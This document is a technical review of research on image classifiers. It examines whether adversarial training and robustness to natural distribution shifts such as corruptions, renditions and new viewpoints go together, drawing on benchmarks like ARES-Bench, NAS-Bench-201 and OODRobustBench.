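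Tang and colleagues then trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They did the same with MLP-Mixer, a design that uses neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of Transformers. The attack score below is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in a set, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255. The ImageNet-C score is 100% minus mCE.

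| Network and recipe | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack score | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, basic | Ordinary | 66.7% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
| ViT-B/16, basic | Half attacked | 70.0% | 51.7% | 42.3% |
| Mixer-B/16, basic | Ordinary | 62.6% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| Mixer-B/16, basic | Half attacked | 68.3% | 32.4% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16, stronger | Ordinary | 75.1% | 18.7% | 41.5% |
| ViT-B/16, stronger | Half attacked | 74.7% | 75.8% | 48.5% |

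Tang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is "universally effective" for Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The results are impressive, but the basic recipe exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out most of the data augmentation that Transformers usually need, so almost any extra regularization might help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9% to 40.5% without adversarial training. Pre-training on a larger set of images raised it to 50.2%.

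Adversarial training still added 7 points on ImageNet-C with the stronger recipe, which includes more augmentation. But that experiment trained with a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255, and attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 caused errors on almost all the images the model had classified correctly. Accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 6.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

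Training for natural robustness usually didn't help against attacks. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4% to 44.3% and Mixer-B/16's from 26.6% to 40.3%. But data augmentation lowered robustness to the combined attacks in most cases, as did the larger pre-training set.

Some general training choices moved both scores in the same direction. Replacing the usual optimizer with AdamW raised MobileNetV3's accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2% to 36.5%. In larger convolutional networks, the same change usually lowered both kinds of robustness. If the models on a leaderboard differ in how well they were trained, their two scores could therefore be correlated without either kind of robustness causing the other.

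### Methods that combine both kinds of training

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a training method that uses attacks to improve accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. AdvProp modifies batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so AdvProp gives each kind its own normalization layers and shares the rest of the network between them. Each training step attacks the images using the normalization layers for attacked images, computes the loss for clean and attacked images separately, and uses both losses to update the shared parameters. At test time, the network uses only the normalization layers for clean images.

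For EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, Xie and colleagues report improvements of 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C and 7.0 on ImageNet-A. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports similar gains for ResNet-50, including 6.0 points on ImageNet-R. Training on adversarial examples can therefore improve performance on new kinds of pictures as well as on corrupted ones. These gains don't imply that the network resists attacks, because the tests measure natural robustness and the clean layers that AdvProp uses at test time never process attacked images during training.

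Kireev and colleagues compared AdvProp with plain ℓ∞ adversarial training at a tuned budget. The two were almost equally accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 82.9% and 82.7%, though AdvProp was more accurate on clean images. In fog, AdvProp scored 88.2%, nearly matching the 88.5% of ordinary training, while ℓ2 adversarial training scored 77.5%. But on Gaussian noise, AdvProp was about 6 points less accurate than the ℓ2-trained network.

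Their own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs a network's internal responses as well as the image. LPIPS uses these responses to measure how different two images look. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance takes a lot of computation, so RLAT perturbs the responses directly, whether or not a real image could produce the perturbed responses. On ImageNet-100, adding RLAT to AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 52.3% to 54.8%. On CIFAR-10, adding it to a stronger version of AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%.

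A model can be highly accurate on corrupted images and still have almost no robustness at the usual attack budgets, as the OODRobustBench table shows for the model from Kireev and colleagues. Training with their small budgets does improve robustness to small ℓ2 attacks, so whether it produces both kinds of robustness depends on the attack budget used in the test.

RobustAugMix aims more directly at both. According to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), it minimizes

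L(f(x), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ) )

where g(x) is a randomly augmented image and x + δ is an attacked one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the three sets of predicted probabilities differ, and λ sets how much this counts. The network therefore learns to give the same answer to the clean, augmented and attacked images. On X-rays, this improved clean accuracy and kept the network robust to noise and attacks, but at the cost of some accuracy under attack.

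Another approach is to search for the worst natural change during training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares this with training on random natural changes, using pictures of traffic signs in simulated snow and rain. The difference was not statistically significant in three of the four cases. The strength of the changes used in training mattered, much as the attack budget did for Kireev and colleagues. Training on severe snow worked better in moderate to heavy snow, while training on milder snow worked slightly better in light snow.

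## Comparisons across many trained models

Controlled experiments cover only the networks that researchers can afford to train. Downloading existing models and testing each on both attacks and natural changes costs less and covers many more designs, training sets and methods, but the models differ in many ways at once.

### Synthetic changes and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which required about a billion predictions. The models included 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. The conditions included 38 types of corruption, PGD attacks with small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

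One study tested whether models that are robust to synthetic changes are also robust to new photographs. It compared the models' effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts, so that differences in clean accuracy would not distort the results. Among the models with a robustness technique or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness under attack. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 6% of the variation for corruptions and almost none for attacks. The other natural shifts gave similar results.

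These correlations are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest value highlighted is 2.1 points, and most models were close to zero. ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, so sampling error can move a model's accuracy by about half a point. Noise of that size would hide a modest relation but not a large benefit, and some of these models had substantial effective robustness to corruptions or attacks while gaining little or nothing on ImageNetV2.

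### The ImageNet-R exception

The results are very different for ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there, the highest of any model trained without extra data. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it was also more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without adversarial training.

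The gap between these two numbers is informative. Write f for the ordinary network, f′ for the adversarially trained one and β for the accuracy that clean accuracy predicts. From the definitions,

effective robustness − relative robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f′))

If the ordinary network lies on the baseline, acc₂(f) equals β(acc₁(f)), and the right-hand side is the loss on ImageNet-R expected from the drop in clean accuracy, here 22.7 − 5.7 = 17 points. Adversarial training therefore made up for this loss and added another 5.7 points.

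Other methods also helped on ImageNet-R. A network trained with AdvProp, which keeps separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images, had an effective robustness of 7.5 points and an accuracy of 57.8%, the highest of any model trained without extra data. Combining two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Synthetic training can therefore help with some natural shifts. The weak correlations on ImageNetV2 mean only that it doesn't help with that shift, in which the new pictures are ordinary photographs much like the old ones.

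### The role of training data

Taori and colleagues found that training on more data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though it did not do so consistently. On the shifts to new datasets, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and some models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had −0.23 points.

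To study the effect of quantity alone, they trained models on random portions of ImageNet, from half to 1/32 of the images, and on subsets with fewer classes. Training on larger portions raised accuracy but did not increase effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This suggests that the big datasets help because of their variety, since a random half of ImageNet contains much the same kinds of pictures as the whole. They also mention that extra data may instead start to help only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet.

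More recent work suggests that the choice of training images also matters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four networks with the same design, trained on different collections of captioned web images. Their failure rates differed by at most 5 percentage points under mild corruptions, but ranged from 29.6% to 51.6% under the most severe ones. A network trained on a very large collection did better than one trained on a 400-million-image version, but failed 32–39% more often than the network whose data came from several curated sources. With only four networks, other differences in training could explain part of this. Li and colleagues also argue that good results on familiar corruptions may just mean that the training data contained similar pictures.

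Extra training data helps adversarial robustness much less than natural robustness. In their comparison of 326 ImageNet models, Hesse and colleagues matched 16 Transformers trained on ImageNet alone with 16 trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 14 million images. The models trained on the larger dataset kept more of their clean accuracy on corrupted images (75% versus 69%) but less under AutoAttack (5% versus 9%). If a leaderboard contains many models trained on large datasets, this difference alone could weaken or reverse the correlation between the two kinds of robustness.

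### The design of ARES-Bench

Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench to study the two kinds of robustness together. Its 55 models cover five families of convolutional networks and four families of Transformers, mostly in several sizes. They also cover four kinds of training:

- ordinary training on ImageNet
- pre-training on ImageNet-21K
- self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from images without labels
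- adversarial training, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255

The natural score averages results on ten datasets. Three are ordinary test sets or close to it: the ImageNet test set, the same images with improved labels, and ImageNetV2. The other seven are more strongly shifted: ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-V. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in other styles, which removes most of their original texture. ImageNet-V contains 10,000 pictures of 3D objects from viewpoints that an attack method selected because they cause mistakes.

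For adversarial robustness, Liu and colleagues used three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) and five black-box attacks, which find a change that fools one network and then try it on another. For the white-box attacks, they plotted accuracy across a range of attack budgets instead of reporting it at a single budget. Which of two ResNet-152 models was more accurate depended on the attack budget. One that other researchers had trained with a budget of 16/255 was less accurate than Liu and colleagues' own model at an attack budget of 4/255 (41.0% against 46.7%) but more accurate at 8/255.

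Among the adversarially trained models, a large Swin Transformer had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 62.3%, followed by a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with 60.1%. Adversarially trained models that did well under white-box attacks also tended to resist black-box attacks.

Pre-training affected the two kinds of robustness differently. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised the natural score of ViT-L, the largest plain Vision Transformer, from 35.4% to 57.4%. Itаlso made the ViT models more robust to attacks, but made Swin less robust. One self-supervised method, MAE, raised ViT-B's natural score from 35.8% to 48.1% but made it easier to attack. Another, MoCo v3, made ResNet-50 harder to attack and left its natural score almost unchanged (34.1% and 34.2%). Without adversarial training, all of these models were far less robust to attacks than the adversarially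 trained ones.

### The claimed trade-off, dataset by dataset

Liu and colleagues' main conclusion is that each network design has an "inherent trade-off" between adversarial and natural robustness, because adversarial training lowered the natural score of almost every design. The exceptions were ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, whose score rose from 34.0% to 35.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked images act as extra data augmentation, which ViT needs more than other designs because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images. Tang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, since dropout and larger training sets also helped an under-regularized ViT.

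The natural score is a poor basis for such a general claim, because part of the drop is just lower accuracy on the three ordinary test sets. Separating the two groups of datasets gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Network | All ten datasets | The three ordinary test sets | The seven shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −3.9 | −9.7 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | −2.2 | −5.9 | −0.7 |
| Swin-B | −4.7 | −6.2 | −4.1 |
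| ConvNeXt-L | −6.6 | −6.0 | −6.9 |
| ViT-B | +3.3 | −1.3 | +5.2 |

For the two ResNets, most of the apparent loss of natural robustness is a loss of clean accuracy. This isn't true of ConvNeXt-L, which loses slightly more accuracy on the shifted sets than on the ordinary ones.

Both results depend heavily on whether ImageNet-A is included. The dataset consists of images that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores 0.1% on it and almost any change to the network will look like an improvement. Without ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's average loss of accuracy on shifted images rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points. ConvNeXt-L's average loss instead drops from 6.9 to 3.5 points, because its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 41.3% to 14.1%. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises very steeply with clean accuracy, so a modest loss of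 clean accuracy can cause a large loss on ImageNet-A.

ARES-Bench has 11 designs for which both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version are available from the same group's tables. Looking at each dataset separately reveals a much clearer pattern than any average. (The ImageNet-C score is 100% minus mCE.)

| Dataset | Designs that improved with adversarial training | Average change, in points |
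|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 0 of 11 | −6.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 10 of 11 | +7.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11 of 11 | +4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8 of 11 | +3.4 |
| ImageNet-V | 0 of 11 | −6.6 |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 11 | −7.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 1 of 11 | −9.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 1 of 11 | −12.3 |

Adversarial training usually helped when the picture's style changed and hurt when the viewpoint, background or photo quality changed. Liu and colleagues note the gains on the three style datasets and attribute them to greater reliance on shape. The word "inherent" is too strong, because a benchmark of drawings and paintings would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same models.

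### Comparing models with similar clean accuracy

The average change still reflects both robustness and clean accuracy, which fell for all 11 designs. Comparing an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one of similar clean accuracy roughly separates the two. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 is slightly less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, so if it scores higher on shifted images, better clean accuracy can't be the reason.

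| | ResNet-152, adversarial | ResNet-50, ordinary | ViT-B, adversarial | ViT-L, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 57 million | 24 million | 83 million | 290 million |
| Clean accuracy | 72.4% | 75.9% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.2% | 35.4% | 50.7% | 33.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 16.7% | 7.4% | 22.2% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.9% | 23.0% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.4% | 23.3% | 36.6% | 35.4% |
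| ObjectNet | 13.0% | 17.9% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| ImageNet-V | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 is much better than the ResNet-50 on the three style datasets, about equal on ImageNet-C, and worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. But it has more than twice as many parameters, and larger networks tend to be more robust to natural changes.

The ordinary ResNet-152 provides an estimate of how much of the difference comes from size. It scores 40.5% on ImageNet-R, so moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 adds 5.1 points and adversarial training adds another 6.7. On ImageNet-Sketch, size adds 4.9 points and adversarial training only 2.0. On ImageNet-C, size adds 7.4 points and adversarial training removes 6.3, which explains the near tie there.

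The ViT comparison is a useful check because the ordinary model is the larger one. The adversarially trained ViT-B still does much better on the style datasets and worse on ImageNet-V, so size can't explain those results. Unlike the ResNet-152, it also does slightly better on ObjectNet. This comparison is imperfect too, because ordinary training on ImageNet alone works poorly for ViT-L, which is no more accurate than ViT-B despite having over three times as many parameters.

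These comparisons agree with what Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R. They also suggest that lower clean accuracy explains part of the loss on ImageNet-C but not the losses on new viewpoints.

### Frequency bias

To investigate why adversarial training helps with style, Liu and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies the models need. They passed each image through a filter that keeps only the low frequencies, and gradually let in finer detail. For each image x that the model classifies correctly, they recorded the smallest cutoff f_c(x) at which it gives the right answer. The model's frequency bias is the average:

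frequency bias = (1/N′) × the sum of f_c(x) over the N′ correctly classified images

A low value means the model can recognize most images from coarse patterns alone. For all 14 designs measured, the adversarially trained version had the lower value. The value fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B and from 28.6 to 25.7 for XCiT-L, another Transformer.

This fits the results on drawings and repainted photographs, which lose much of the original fine texture but keep the outlines of objects. It also fits the Fourier experiments of Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies. But removing fine detail does not make an unfamiliar angle more familiar, so there is no reason to expect an improvement on ObjectNet or ImageNet-V.

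Frequency bias is less useful for comparing adversarially trained models with each other. Across those 14 models, its correlation with accuracy under AutoAttack is about −0.5. ResNet-50 has a lower frequency bias than ConvNeXt-S (22.8 against 23.9), yet its robust accuracy is 20 points lower. Each model's frequency bias is also averaged over only the images it classifies correctly, so the set of images differs between models.

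### Comparisons from 2025

Hesse and colleagues include 11 matched pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models, several from ARES-Bench. They divide each robustness score by clean accuracy. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new domains, which seems to contradict the trade-off that Liu and colleagues report.

The choice of datasets probably explains most of this. Hesse and colleagues measured robustness to new domains with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet and two sets that reduce objects to edges or silhouettes. All five change the image style, and none tests new viewpoints or backgrounds. The improvement was also small, from 0.60 to 0.63, and not statistically significant. Average clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, so actual accuracy on these datasets probably fell a little, from about 49% to 47%.

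Their study also shows how a weak attack can create a false relation. Their main attack score combines FGSM and PGD, and they repeated the comparisons with AutoAttack. The scores below are shares of clean accuracy, given before and after each change in training.

| Change in training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack | Corruptions | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
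| Self-supervised pre-training, then training on ImageNet | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| A1, a modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so the two attack columns aren't directly comparable and probably use different budgets. Models can still be compared within each column. When adversarial robustness is measured with FGSM and PGD, self-supervised pre-training appears to improve both adversarial and natural robustness, while the A1 recipe appears to greatly improve adversarial robustness but reduce natural robustness. Under AutoAttack, the gain from pre-training disappears and the gain from A1 is only 2 points. The drop to 0.06 on corruptions is so large that it may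 be due to a problem with the test, which is worth repeating before drawing any conclusion.

As with corruptions, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to new styles across all 326 models (p = 0.15), but they found a correlation of 0.69 in the smaller pool similar to ARES-Bench's. Using AutoAttack lowered the average attack score from 0.20 to 0.04 but didn't change their statistically significant conclusions about correlations. Almost all the models scored near zero under AutoAttack, so their ranking is weak evidence of which ordinary models are harder to attack.

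*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* covers a wider range of benchmarks, including tests of how closely models match human behavior and brain activity. The behavioral scores often correlated negatively with robust accuracy at medium and large budgets. Many of the strongest positive correlations were with benchmarks that involve texture. Evidently, no single "natural" score can substitute for all the others.

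### Thousands of designs trained alike

Downloaded models are hard to compare partly because their developers used different training recipes. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided this problem by testing every network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on automatic network design. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution or no operation at all. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which yield 6,466 distinct networks. All were trained with the same recipe, with flipping and cropping as the only data augmentation.

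Jung and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack at several ℓ∞ budgets, and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five severities. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters but different designs, average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Clean accuracy correlated more strongly with accuracy on corrupted images than with accuracy under attack. But the networks' rankings varied so much from one corruption to another that the researchers call them "mostly uncorrelated".

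Three different designs performed best on clean images, under adversarial attack and on corrupted images. Any two of these designs differ in only two or three of their six operations.

Jung and colleagues also ran automatic searches for good designs, once using clean accuracy as the target and once using accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 1/255. The results of the most successful search method, averaged over 100 runs, were:

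| Target of the search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 56.90% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 56.57% |

Choosing designs that resist FGSM raised accuracy under PGD by 7 points but lowered accuracy on corruptions by 0.3 points. The other three search methods also produced slightly lower corruption accuracy when they selected for resistance to attacks. Higher corruption accuracy was possible, since the best design in the collection reaches 58.55%. In ordinarily trained networks, a design can therefore become noticeably harder to attack with small changes to the input without handling corruptions better.

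### The same designs after adversarial training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained the same 6,466 designs again, but adversarially, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They repeated this for three datasets and three random starting points, using about 107,000 GPU hours.

Now the two kinds of robustness were closely related. Wu and colleagues computed rank correlations between accuracy under PGD and accuracy on each type of corruption at the highest severity. With an attack budget of 8/255, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99 for 14 of the 15 types. The remaining type, changes in image contrast, had a correlation of −0.57. They conclude that searching for a good design among adversarially trained networks can guarantee robustness to shifted data.

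Clean accuracy could account for nearly all of the correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy under corruption. In these networks, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD had a rank correlation of 0.985. If accuracy under some corruption also had a correlation of 0.985 with clean accuracy, and nothing else connected it with accuracy under attack, the correlation between the two robustness scores would be about 0.985 × 0.985 = 0.97, which is typical of the reported values. Some designs in the collection lack most of their connections and do badly on every test.

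Designs that did better under attack tended to do worse on contrast, which clean accuracy can't explain. The controlled experiments also found losses on contrast. However, contrast and fog at the highest severity were too hard for most of these networks, so the differences in accuracy may be small even though the ranking is fairly consistent.

Wu and colleagues also compared their networks with the ordinarily trained versions:

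| Scores compared across the 6,466 designs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy, both after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy, both after ordinary training | 0.322 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training | 0.382 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training and PGD accuracy after adversarial training | 0.970 |

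A design's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its robustness after adversarial training much better than its accuracy under attack after ordinary training does. The main reason is probably that ordinarily trained networks have almost no accuracy left at a budget of 8/255, so differences between their scores are mostly noise. In an example entry from Jung and colleagues' database, accuracy under PGD is 29.5% at 1/255, 0.2% at 3/255 and zero at 8/255.

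### Why these comparisons can't establish cause

If models with higher robust accuracy also classify foggy images more accurately, resisting attacks may help in fog, or something else, such as a larger network, may have improved both scores separately. Adding more models of the same kind measures the correlation more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is true.

Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted effective robustness to new datasets better than most other synthetic tests did. They report that this correlation isn't causal, since models trained on either corruption had no substantial effective robustness to new datasets.

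Controlling for clean accuracy removes only one confounder. It can also remove too much, because someone choosing a model would want to know about any loss of accuracy on shifted images, including the part that comes from lower clean accuracy.

The matched pairs in ARES-Bench come closer to an experiment, but they aren't fully controlled, because Liu and colleagues downloaded most of the ordinary models and trained many of the adversarial ones themselves. The ordinary Wide-ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 81.5%, above even the larger ResNets, probably because its developers used a better training recipe. On the seven shifted datasets, the adversarially trained version is 9.3 points worse than the ordinary one, compared with 1.4 points for ResNet-50. The recipe probably explains part of the larger gap.

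Some of the models in these comparisons are also closely related. ARES-Bench, for example, includes three sizes of ConvNeXt from the same developers, trained in much the same way. If one of them does well on drawings, the other two probably will too, so together they provide less evidence than three independent models would. The usual p-values are calculated as if every model were independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

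All the networks in NAS-Bench-201 were trained with the same recipe, so its data supports some causal conclusions. If the scores of two designs differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the design must be responsible. But this doesn't show that one score affects the other. For example, replacing a missing connection with a convolution might improve accuracy under attack and accuracy in fog for unrelated reasons.

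Developers can raise adversarial robustness only by changing something else about a model, such as its architecture or training, and the effect on natural robustness depends on what they change. In ARES-Bench, replacing an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B raises robust accuracy and also raises accuracy on ObjectNet from 9.1% to 15.5%. Training a Swin-B adversarially instead of normally also makes it far more robust to attacks, but lowers its accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.5% to 15.5%.

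## Tests that combine the two kinds or lie between them

To find out whether fog or a different camera makes an attack easier, someone has to attack images that have already changed.

### Attacks on shifted images

Li and colleagues built OODRobustBench for this purpose. In the version published at ICML 2024, they tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They downloaded 187 and trained the rest. The three main groups are 396 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 239 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 56 ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

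The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are common corruptions, each at five severities. The other eight are image collections, four for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet).

Each model therefore needs 80 rounds of attacks, including one on the ordinary test set. AutoAttack would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On ordinary images, the two attacks' results differed by an average of 0.16 points. In a comparison on shifted images for ten models, MM5 overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so using it is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

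Dataset shift lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, 20 points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 group and 27 points on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, fog lowered robust accuracy by 30 points, contrast changes by 32 and pictures in other artistic styles by 38.

The table shows four models from their lists. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary images and the second is for shifted ones. The last column is robust accuracy divided by accuracy before the attack, which gives the share of correct answers that stay correct under the attack.

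| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, most robust | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, least robust of 20 listed | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 52% → 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, most robust | 95.5% → 80.0% | 85.0% → 60.8% | 89% → 76% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, most robust | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% |

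Natural changes made the attack easier for all four models. For the leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, the attack overturned 24% of the correct answers on ordinary images but 42% on shifted ones. This is probably because a shift often leaves an image on the correct side of the decision boundary but closer to it, so the attacker needs a smaller change.

This model lost 26.3 points of robust accuracy in total. If the attack had overturned the same share of correct answers on shifted images as it did on unshifted images, robust accuracy would have been 57.7%, a loss of 13 points. A tester could have predicted that half of the loss from separate scores for attacks and natural changes, but could find the other 13 points only by attacking the shifted images.

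Li and colleagues report that more robust models lose more robust accuracy under distribution shift, and conclude that progress on ordinary images brings diminishing returns. The leading model lost 26 percentage points, compared with 18 for the least robust model in the table, but it kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 58%). The conclusion therefore depends on whether one measures the loss in percentage points or as a proportion.

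### A nearly straight line

Li and colleagues found that, for most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts robust accuracy on shifted images. A straight line fitted to the two scores explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on shifted images (R² above 0.9).

Their published figures for individual models imply the following lines for the average over all shifts, with x as robust accuracy on ordinary images in percent:

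- CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: 0.713x − 5.2
- ImageNet, ℓ∞: 0.486x − 5.8

A 10-point improvement on ordinary images usually comes with an improvement of about 7 points on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 5 points on shifted ImageNet photographs, but only about one point on foggy ImageNet photographs.

The OODRobustBench project page notes that RobustBench had found a similar linear trend, but with only 39 models and three shifts. The page also argues that the trend was not guaranteed, because accuracy and adversarial robustness usually trade off.

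Both of the line's axes measure accuracy under attack, so it shows that adversarial robustness carries over from ordinary images to shifted ones, not that adversarial and natural robustness are linked. A test of that link would compare robust accuracy on ordinary images with unattacked accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between those two scores on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet.

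This lack of correlation seems to contradict the correlation of +0.88 among 20 leading models in an earlier version of the same benchmark. The larger collection includes many CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues trained themselves, some of which are accurate but not very robust. They attribute the lack of correlation to these models, so the result again depends on which models are included.

Adversarial training also seems to make unattacked accuracy on corrupted images easier to predict from ordinary accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the R² between the two was about 0 for ordinarily trained models and 0.84 for adversarially trained ones. The comparison is inexact because the figure for ordinarily trained models comes from another study, whose researchers rescaled the accuracies before fitting their line.

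### Models that collapse in noise

The line fits less well for noise, fog, contrast changes, ImageNet-A and the restyled CIFAR-10 pictures. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker CIFAR-10 models, the fit got worse for several of these shifts. The line is therefore least reliable for the better models, which people are most likely to use.

The most extreme exception is a network trained with a method called HAT. Gaussian noise lowered its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9 points for all models in its group. A network trained with another method, AWP, has the same design and looks almost identical on the usual scores:

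| Score | HAT | AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on shifted images | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Robust accuracy on ordinary images | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust accuracy on shifted images | 35.1% | 38.2% |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would have no reason to suspect a problem with the HAT network. The last row shows the problem but understates it, because it averages the network's collapse under noise with its results on many other shifts.

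Three other published networks trained with HAT did not collapse, so HAT itself is probably not the cause. Adversarially trained models that also used AutoAugment consistently collapsed. This is surprising, because Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment greatly improved ordinary networks' accuracy in noise. AutoAugment may train a network to classify noisy images correctly without moving the decision boundary far from them. Li and colleagues suspect one of AutoAugment's transformations but did not establish the cause.

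### The predicted ceiling

If the line continued to 100% robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy on shifted images would be 0.713 × 100 − 5.2, or about 66%. The predicted ceiling is 71% for the ℓ2 group and 43% for ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods are unlikely to produce high robustness under shift.

The prediction extrapolates the trend a long way, since the best ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of about 60%. A model with perfect robust accuracy would also need perfect clean accuracy, which none of the models used to fit the line has. The ceiling is best read as describing current methods, not as a limit on what is possible.

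Most techniques seem to move models along the line rather than above it. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, adding real training images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on ordinary images and from 35.9% to 42.6% on shifted ones. The gain on shifted images was 6.7 points, close to the 6.3 that the line predicts.

The choice of network design matters slightly more. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ViT-B was 1.5 points above the line and a ResNet-152 was 1.3 points below it. Training on corruptions alone didn't help. The two corruption-trained models that fail under attack on ordinary images also fail on shifted ones. One attempt to combine training on several attacks with a method for handling shifted data reached 26.2% on shifted images, while plain adversarial training of the same network reached 30.2%.

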